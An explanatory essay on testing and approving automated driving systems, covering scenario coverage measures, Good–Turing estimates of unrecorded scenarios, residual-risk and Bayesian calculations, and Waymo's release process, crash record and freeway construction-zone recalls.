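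A fixed list of scenarios sets the same minimum for every manufacturer and makes results easier to compare. But developers can tune a vehicle to the list, and it leaves out anything its writers did not think of. France's transport directorate, DGITM (2025), acknowledges that a finite list could conflict with covering as many situations as possible. It proposes keeping the listed scenarios abstract so that each one covers many concrete cases. Under the UN rules, assessors will also run confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let them choose the scenarios for these tests based on the system's design and the claims in the safety case. This would make tuning harder if the manufacturer does not know the choice in advance.

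### Five measures of coverage

The table below lists five common measures. Each one can reach 100% while an important case is missing.

| Measure | What engineers count | What 100% can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD conditions | Listed conditions, such as rain or night, that appear in at least one test | Rain at night, if the tests had only dry nights and rainy days |
| Scenario types | Types in the catalogue with at least one test | Hard cut-ins, if the only test had a 40 m gap |
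| Parameter ranges | Intervals of gap, speed and other values that contain a test | A failure between two tested values |
| Combinations | Pairs or triples of conditions tested together | A failure that needs one more condition |
| Competencies shown | Required skills that the vehicle has demonstrated | The same skill in a different setting |

When parameter ranges are divided into intervals, the measured coverage depends on how wide the intervals are. For example, Autoware.Universe's crashes with a right-turning vehicle all began at times to collision of 1.14 to 1.25 s. A team using half-second intervals could run one test at 1.4 s, see the software pass and mark the whole interval from 1.0 to 1.5 s as covered, missing the crashes. Narrower intervals reduce this problem but require many more tests. For the cut-in, intervals of 5 m and 1 m/s divide the full range into 165 cells, while intervals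 of 1 m and 0.2 m/s divide it into 4,125.

A test set can cover every pair of operating conditions and still miss many combinations of three. Suppose an ODD has ten conditions, such as weather, light and road type, with three possible values each. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full combinations, but only 45 × 9 = 405 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 pairs, and 15 well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all. There are also 120 × 27 = 3,240 triples, and each test covers 120, so the 15 tests cover at most 1,800. A team that used them could report 100% coverage of pairs with at least 44% of triples untested. Those could easily include a triple that triggers a fault, such as a motorcycle at night on a wet road.

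**Competencies.** Autoware.Universe never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk but usually hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere. If the list of competencies had contained a single entry for responding to pedestrians, and the team had tested it only at crosswalks, the vehicle would have scored 100% on it.

A coverage percentage also depends on which conditions are on the list. If a team has tested 45 of 50 listed conditions, its coverage is 90%. Removing four untested conditions from the list raises this to 98% without another test. That is legitimate if the software prevents the vehicle from driving itself in those conditions, so a reviewer should compare the list with the software's built-in limits.

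Coverage also depends on how combinations are weighted. An unweighted measure counts rare and common combinations equally, whereas weighting by exposure gives rare ones very little effect on the result. In the earlier library of 1,000 hard cut-ins, two involved a motorcycle on a wet road at night, so tests that omitted only this combination would still cover 99.8% of the library. Reporting both the weighted and unweighted figures helps, along with a list of the untested combinations.

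Engineers can check the catalogue itself by measuring how much of the recorded driving time fits one of its scenario types. If 8% fits none of them, someone should watch those clips. However, a very broad type such as "driving along a lane" can bring this measure close to 100% while including very different situations that then go unnoticed.

Coverage percentages from simulation, track and road tests can't simply be added, because the three often cover the same cases. A simulated case should also count only if the simulator is reliable in those conditions, which qualification under ISO/PAS 34506 is meant to establish. Suppose the ODD has 200 combinations and a team simulates 190 of them, but 60 of those are on wet roads and the simulator is qualified only for dry ones. The simulation then covers 130 combinations. If track tests cover 15 of the wet combinations and road tests another 10, the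 combined coverage is 155 of 200, or 78%. Counting all 190 simulated combinations would have given 95% for simulation alone.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

All five measures start from a list, so they cannot count situations that nobody has listed. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before:

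P(unseen type) ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of recorded scenarios and n₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 20 types appear once among 10,000 recordings, the estimate is 20 / 10,000 = 0.2%.

To see why this works, suppose an engineer removes one of the 10,000 recordings at random. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if that type appeared exactly once, which is true of 20 recordings, so the chance is 0.2%. If the recordings are independent and traffic does not change, the next recording has about the same chance of being a new type.

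The estimate has a standard error of about √(n₁ + 2n₂) / N, where n₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice. With eight such types, the standard error is √36 / 10,000 = 0.06%, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08% to 0.32%.

A probability of 0.2% means that about one encounter in 500 would be of an unrecorded type. If a driverless taxi meets 30 scenarios an hour, it would meet an unrecorded type about every 17 hours, and a fleet of 100 taxis, each driving 18 hours a day, would do so about 108 times a day. Many of these encounters would be harmless. The estimate does not measure how many would cause harm, which is a separate part of judging residual risk.

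The tests can miss more types of encounter than the recordings do, because a team may not have tested every type it recorded. If the recorded but untested types make up 1.5% of the recordings, about 1.7% of future encounters would be of types missing from the tests, including types that were never recorded.

### When the estimate is wrong

**The recordings may not be independent.** A street parade might fill 30 clips in a row. Its type would then appear 30 times and not count towards n₁, even though the fleet met only one parade. Counting whole drives is safer. Suppose the 10,000 clips come from 500 drives of 20 clips each, and 45 types occurred on only one drive, including 25 that filled several clips. By the same reasoning as before, a new drive would contain an average of 45 / 500 = 0.09 unrecorded types, or about one in every 11 drives. The estimate from single clips, multiplied by the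 20 clips in a drive, is only 20 × 0.2% = 0.04, or one in every 25 drives.

**Traffic may change.** The estimate applies only to future driving that resembles the recordings. Suppose all 10,000 recordings were made in dry weather, 10% of future driving will be in rain, and 3% of encounters in rain are of unrecorded types. The true figure is then 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.48%, more than twice the estimate and well outside its confidence interval. The same problem arises when a developer extends the ODD to another district or when electric scooters arrive in a city.

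The count should exclude generated scenarios because they are not a sample of traffic. Adding 10,000 generated variants of known types would halve the estimate to 0.1% without providing any new information about real traffic. A library of clips chosen because they are interesting is also unsuitable.

The estimate depends on how finely the team divides situations into types. With a dozen broad types, such as "cut-in" and "pedestrian crossing", every type might appear hundreds of times, giving an estimate of zero. If the team also separates the types by weather, light, road layout and vehicle class, 900 of them might appear exactly once in the same recordings, giving 9%. Both estimates can be right, because each is for a different set of types. The team therefore has to settle on its labels before counting, and the labels should separate situations that could require different behaviour from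 the ADS.

Labelling errors can make the estimate too high or too low. False alarms, such as the school buses that Ramdhan and colleagues' system wrongly reported, can create rare types that never occurred. A classifier with a fixed set of labels may also label a new event as the nearest known type. An engineer can check the 20 types that appear once by watching 20 clips, but finding new events that were labelled as common types requires checking a random sample of the other clips.

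The team can test all these assumptions directly with new recordings. Under the estimate, about two of the next 1,000 scenarios should be of types missing from the existing recordings. If the team finds nine, the estimate is almost certainly too low, since even at the upper end of the confidence interval the chance of nine or more is below 1%. The new recordings should come from different days and places within the ODD, because more clips from the same drives would have the same gaps.

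The estimate does not describe the missing types, so engineers cannot write tests for them. In its guidance on testing, the University of York says that simulation and other controlled methods can show that a system copes with known triggering conditions, but are less suited to arguing that it will cope with unknown ones. The university concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

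### Approval before the uncertainty is resolved

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European approval under Regulation 2022/1426 leaves this uncertainty to be resolved on public roads. Nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an ADS will behave in traffic, Eriksson writes, so the regulation limits the vehicle to an ODD, tests its overall behaviour in scenarios, and relies more on road tests and surveillance after release. In Eriksson's view, this greater reliance on road tests and surveillance removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

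The Good–Turing example supports the first part of this criticism. Ten thousand recordings left 0.2% of encounters unaccounted for, and a larger sample would reduce that figure without bringing it to zero. The regulation allows for this by letting an authority approve a vehicle once it considers the residual risk acceptable. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's lifetime.

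The EU has also limited how many people the uncertainty affects. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that the exemptions for driverless vehicles apply only up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. It adds safety requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h so that the limit can be lifted for that use first. But even 1,500 taxis would meet about 810,000 scenarios a day at the same rates as before, including some 1,600 of unrecorded types.

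The same arithmetic supports monitoring after release. A scenario type that occurs once in a million scenarios has a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 recordings, but a fleet of 100 taxis would encounter it about every 19 days. If the developer notices the first encounter and adds the type to its tests, the whole fleet benefits. According to UN News, the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report performance after release and to fit a data recorder. However, monitoring does not resolve the problem Eriksson raises about the public, because other road users cannot choose whether to take part.

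How much monitoring reveals depends on what data the vehicle saves. The EU regulation lists the events that an ADS must record, including collisions it detects, emergency manoeuvres, failures and stops to reach a safe state. A vehicle that passes close to a pedestrian it never detected might not trigger any of these events. The regulation also requires manufacturers to have processes for collecting data from vehicles and other sources, but a manufacturer that looked only at the listed events would probably miss such a near-collision.

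A fleet should therefore also save a random sample of ordinary driving, and people or a separate perception system should check it for road users that the ADS missed. If the team labels the sample with the original catalogue, it can repeat the Good–Turing estimate every month. If the estimate rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, traffic has probably changed, and the team can look for the cause before the new situations lead to crashes.

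## Judging the risk that remains

Testing never covers every situation, so a company has to decide whether to release a system while some risk is still unmeasured. That decision depends on residual risk, which is the risk of harm that remains after testing and correction, including harm from situations nobody tested. Engineers calculate part of it from the exposures and crash probabilities in the earlier steps, and have to estimate the rest.

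### Adding up known and unseen scenarios

Residual risk per mile is a sum over the known scenario types, plus a term for the types nobody has recorded:

R = Σ (Eᵢ × Pᵢ × Sᵢ) + Eᵤ × Pᵤ × Sᵤ

Here Eᵢ is how often type i occurs per mile, Pᵢ is the chance that it ends in a crash, and Sᵢ is the average harm per crash. The letter u stands for all unseen types together.

Suppose that a vehicle meets one scenario per mile and that the team counts every crash equally, so S is 1. Tests of the known types give a total of 0.1 crashes per million miles. The Good–Turing estimate puts unseen types at 0.2% of encounters. If 1 in 1,000 of those ends in a crash, they add

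0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002 per mile, or 2 crashes per million miles

The total is 2.1, and unseen scenarios account for 95% of it. If the team halved the crash rate in every known scenario, the total would fall only to 2.05. Running more tests of the known scenarios would give a more precise value for the 0.1 they contribute but would not change the 2 from unseen scenarios.

The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 in 100, the unseen types would add 20 crashes per million miles, and at 1 in 100,000 they would add 0.02, less than the known types add. A team can roughly estimate the chance from its own fleet's history, because the first time the fleet meets a new type, the software is handling a situation nobody tested. If 3,000 such first encounters passed without a crash, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that the chance was below 1 in 1,000. This estimate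 may be optimistic, since a fleet tends to meet the more common types first, and the types it hasn't met may be stranger.

A developer can reduce the unseen term by recording more driving, restricting the ODD, or making the vehicle slow down when it does not recognise a situation. Slowing down on a fast road carries risks, however.

### Combining simulation with road miles

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine a prediction from simulation with experience on the road. The tester first expresses the prediction as a prior, a probability distribution for the crash rate before any road driving. A common choice, the gamma distribution, works as if the tester had already seen a crashes in b miles. After k crashes in n miles of real driving, the estimated rate is

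(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose the team uses the simulated rate of 0.1 crashes per million miles as its prior without accounting for the unseen scenarios, which raise the true rate to 2.1. The table shows the estimates, in crashes per million miles, for two levels of trust in the simulation.

| Road driving | Road data alone | Weak prior: 1 crash in 10 million miles | Strong prior: 10 crashes in 100 million miles |
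|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles, 21 crashes | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 100 million miles, 210 crashes | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 million miles, 2,100 crashes | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

With the strong prior, the estimate after 10 million miles is less than a seventh of the true rate. The prior eventually stops mattering, but only long after the release decision. The team could have noticed the problem by comparing the simulation with the road data before combining them, because the simulation predicted one crash in the first 10 million miles and there were 21.

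Even a prior meant to express ignorance affects how many miles are required. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, requires 275 million death-free miles, the same as the calculation at the start. Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative, requires only 176 million. Betschinske and colleagues object that Jeffreys' prior gives more weight to rates near zero, although someone with no prior knowledge should favour no rate over another. They also report that statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian methods reduce the problem of testers deciding during a test when to stop.

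Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit the influence of a prior chosen for convenience. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied a new version of it to automated vehicles. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is no more than a tenth of the limit." Zhao and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper that infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and that the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic result.

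For a record without deaths, that prior is easy to work out. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the limit. The worst case puts all of θ at exactly ε, and the rest just above p, where an unsafe vehicle is most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

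With a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, reaching 95% confidence takes the following distances.

| Prior confidence θ | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who raises their prior confidence from 90% to 94% reduces the testing required by about three-quarters, and one who starts at 95% needs no test. The method avoids assuming too much about the shape of the prior, but it can't show that the initial 90% was justified. If the assessor based that figure on simulations of known scenarios, it again leaves out unseen ones.

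The result also depends heavily on nobody dying during the test. If someone does, the most pessimistic prior could be one that puts the assessor's 90% probability on a death rate of zero. The death would rule out that rate, leaving no confidence. Assessors can avoid this by setting a lowest plausible rate above zero. If that rate is a hundredth of the limit, one death in 76 million miles would reduce the confidence from 95% to 17%.

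Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that road data lacking detail can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. They consider a safety monitor that either allows the vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their illustration, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed ones. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were missed interventions, which are usually more dangerous.

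The monitor's decisions are also hard to label. If it brakes and no collision follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, so part of the "road" evidence also depends on a model.

### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo does not reduce residual risk to a single number. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all from Waymo, write that a fully quantitative total of risks from such different sources is "not currently achievable". The company instead reviews each release against 12 criteria and combines the results by judgement. Several of them correspond to parts of the residual-risk sum:

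- **Predicted collision risk** compares the expected collision rate per million miles, at each level of severity, with an adjusted human rate. The prediction combines real collisions and near-collisions with simulations of what would have happened if events had gone differently.
- **Collision avoidance testing** compares the vehicle with a reference model, such as an unimpaired driver watching the road, in conflicts that other road users start. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.
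- **High-severity assessment** checks coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often the company discovers new ones. This is the closest to the unseen term.
- **Field safety** looks for new risks after release and can suspend all or part of the service.

The other criteria include cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and improper stops. The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a deployment.

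The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, roll the software out in stages and cap the fleet's mileage. At the example's rate of 2.1 crashes per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles would limit the expected number of crashes to 0.21. The cap limits the harm while the company finds out whether its prediction was right, though it doesn't make each mile safer.

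Favarò and colleagues publish no targets. This is the main weakness for outside readers, who cannot tell how much predicted risk the board would accept or how close a given release came to the limit. The company sets the targets before each review, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results, but the safety case team and the reviewer who checks its work are both internal. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness.

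### The road record and the choice of human benchmark

Waymo's safety record is strong on city streets. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is the 82% reduction mentioned at the start. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%. The reduction was largest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. It was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

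The human figure depends on several choices. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Location makes a bigger difference. Waymo's rate is fairly similar across cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmark differs between the two cities.

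The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it suitable for judging whether the service reduces injuries compared with present traffic, but a careful driver might reasonably expect a higher standard. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive driving because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo's rate, such drivers would need fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo also cites, used newer cars as a tougher benchmark. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than for those cars and 92% lower than for all cars, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

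Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%.

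The institute's results vary more between cities, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Its San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%, but the two studies cover different periods and the institute's figure includes crashes without injuries. The institute also warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies do not have to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so even this independent study relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

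Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them, so the 82% figure is not evidence about freeway safety.

Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, but Waymo has not published the crash rates it predicted before each release. Outsiders therefore can't test the release process by checking whether the cars crashed as often as Waymo expected.

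### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025. Within months, its cars had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into lanes closed for construction. According to Neowin, which cites the recall report, a company safety committee began meeting on 20 April 2026 to review an event from 11 April and five others. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems, and NHTSA described the defect as software that might let the vehicle enter a closed construction zone.

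Waymo updated the software from 16 June to detect construction zones and avoid entering them. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of the federal recall entry, gives 25 June as the date freeway driving resumed. Despite the update, three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris.

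Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The DMV noted that they had entered construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

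Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the filing lists 11 cases of cars entering closed lanes and no final fix. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

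Published accounts do not show whether Waymo tested such scenarios before it opened the freeways, or how it tested the June update. If nobody had tested closed lanes, the failure came from a gap in test coverage. If the software passed simulated closures and failed real ones, the simulator may have made cones and signs too easy to detect. Or the tests may have been accurate but too few, and included only closures unlike the one on Route 101. Each explanation would require a different change to the testing process, so a regulator has good reason to ask which is right.

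Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so they don't affect its crash statistics. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that such events are harmless. Even if the 11 entries had been independent, it would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 24% of such entries end in a collision. The cars on Route 101 entered the same closure, so the evidence is probably weaker still. Severity matters most in the residual-risk sum here, because a car at freeway speed could kill someone working in the lane.

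California's rules leave the final judgement to the DMV. According to Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog, the department must be satisfied that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before granting a deployment permit, but the regulations do not define the term. At the federal level, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to identify the competencies a driverless vehicle needs and tests to measure them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA has also proposed new voluntary guidance on topics including "Work Zone Operations", and the public can comment until July 2027.

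### Turning road incidents into tests

An incident on the road shows engineers a scenario that their tests missed or that the software wrongly passed. They can turn it into new tests in five steps:

1. Monitoring flags the event and saves the sensor data.
2. Engineers rebuild the event in simulation and run the old software to confirm that it fails there as it did on the road.
3. They look for the cause and create variants, such as closures with barrels instead of cones, at night or on a bend.
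4. They search other recordings for similar events to estimate exposure.
5. They repair the software, run all the variants, and keep them in the library for every later release.

The process can fail at the first step if monitoring looks only for near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation that tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead picked out the crash 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83% of the time. Both measures did well, but neither would flag a car alone in a closed lane, because there is nothing close ahead of it. The fleet therefore also needs checks for rule violations. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes an event, found by field monitoring, in which a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a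 school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

Step 2 matters because a reconstruction can leave out the cause of the failure. If glare hid the cones on the road but the simulator renders them clearly, the old software will pass the test, and so will any new version, whether or not engineers have fixed the fault.

Even an accurate reconstruction is only one test case. Suppose engineers rebuilt the six April events and the updated software passed them all. If the six were a random sample of closures, that result would rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because the engineers would have used the same six events to design the repair. To show that the software fails in fewer than 1% of closures, they would need to test it on about 300 randomly chosen closures that nobody had used in development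 and see no failures. If the fleet encountered 20 closures a night, a 1% failure rate would put a car in a closed lane once every five nights on average.

Waymo's attempt to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights raises the same concern. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to fix the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the update.

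That count alone does not prove the update useless, because the fleet was also growing. If the cars had committed 10 violations in 1,000 encounters with stopped buses before an update and 15 in 10,000 afterwards, most violations would have come after the update even though the failure rate had fallen by 85%. Judging a repair requires the failure rate, so Waymo would also need to count the buses and closures that its cars handled correctly.

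Adding incidents to the library also reduces the unseen term very slowly. If a newly discovered scenario type makes up one in a million encounters, recording it lowers the unseen share from 0.2% to 0.1999%. Engineers gain more from an incident when they find a cause that also affects other scenarios. For example, a car that gives too little weight to temporary signs might fail at closed ramps, flooded roads and police cordons, and one repair could improve how it handles all three.
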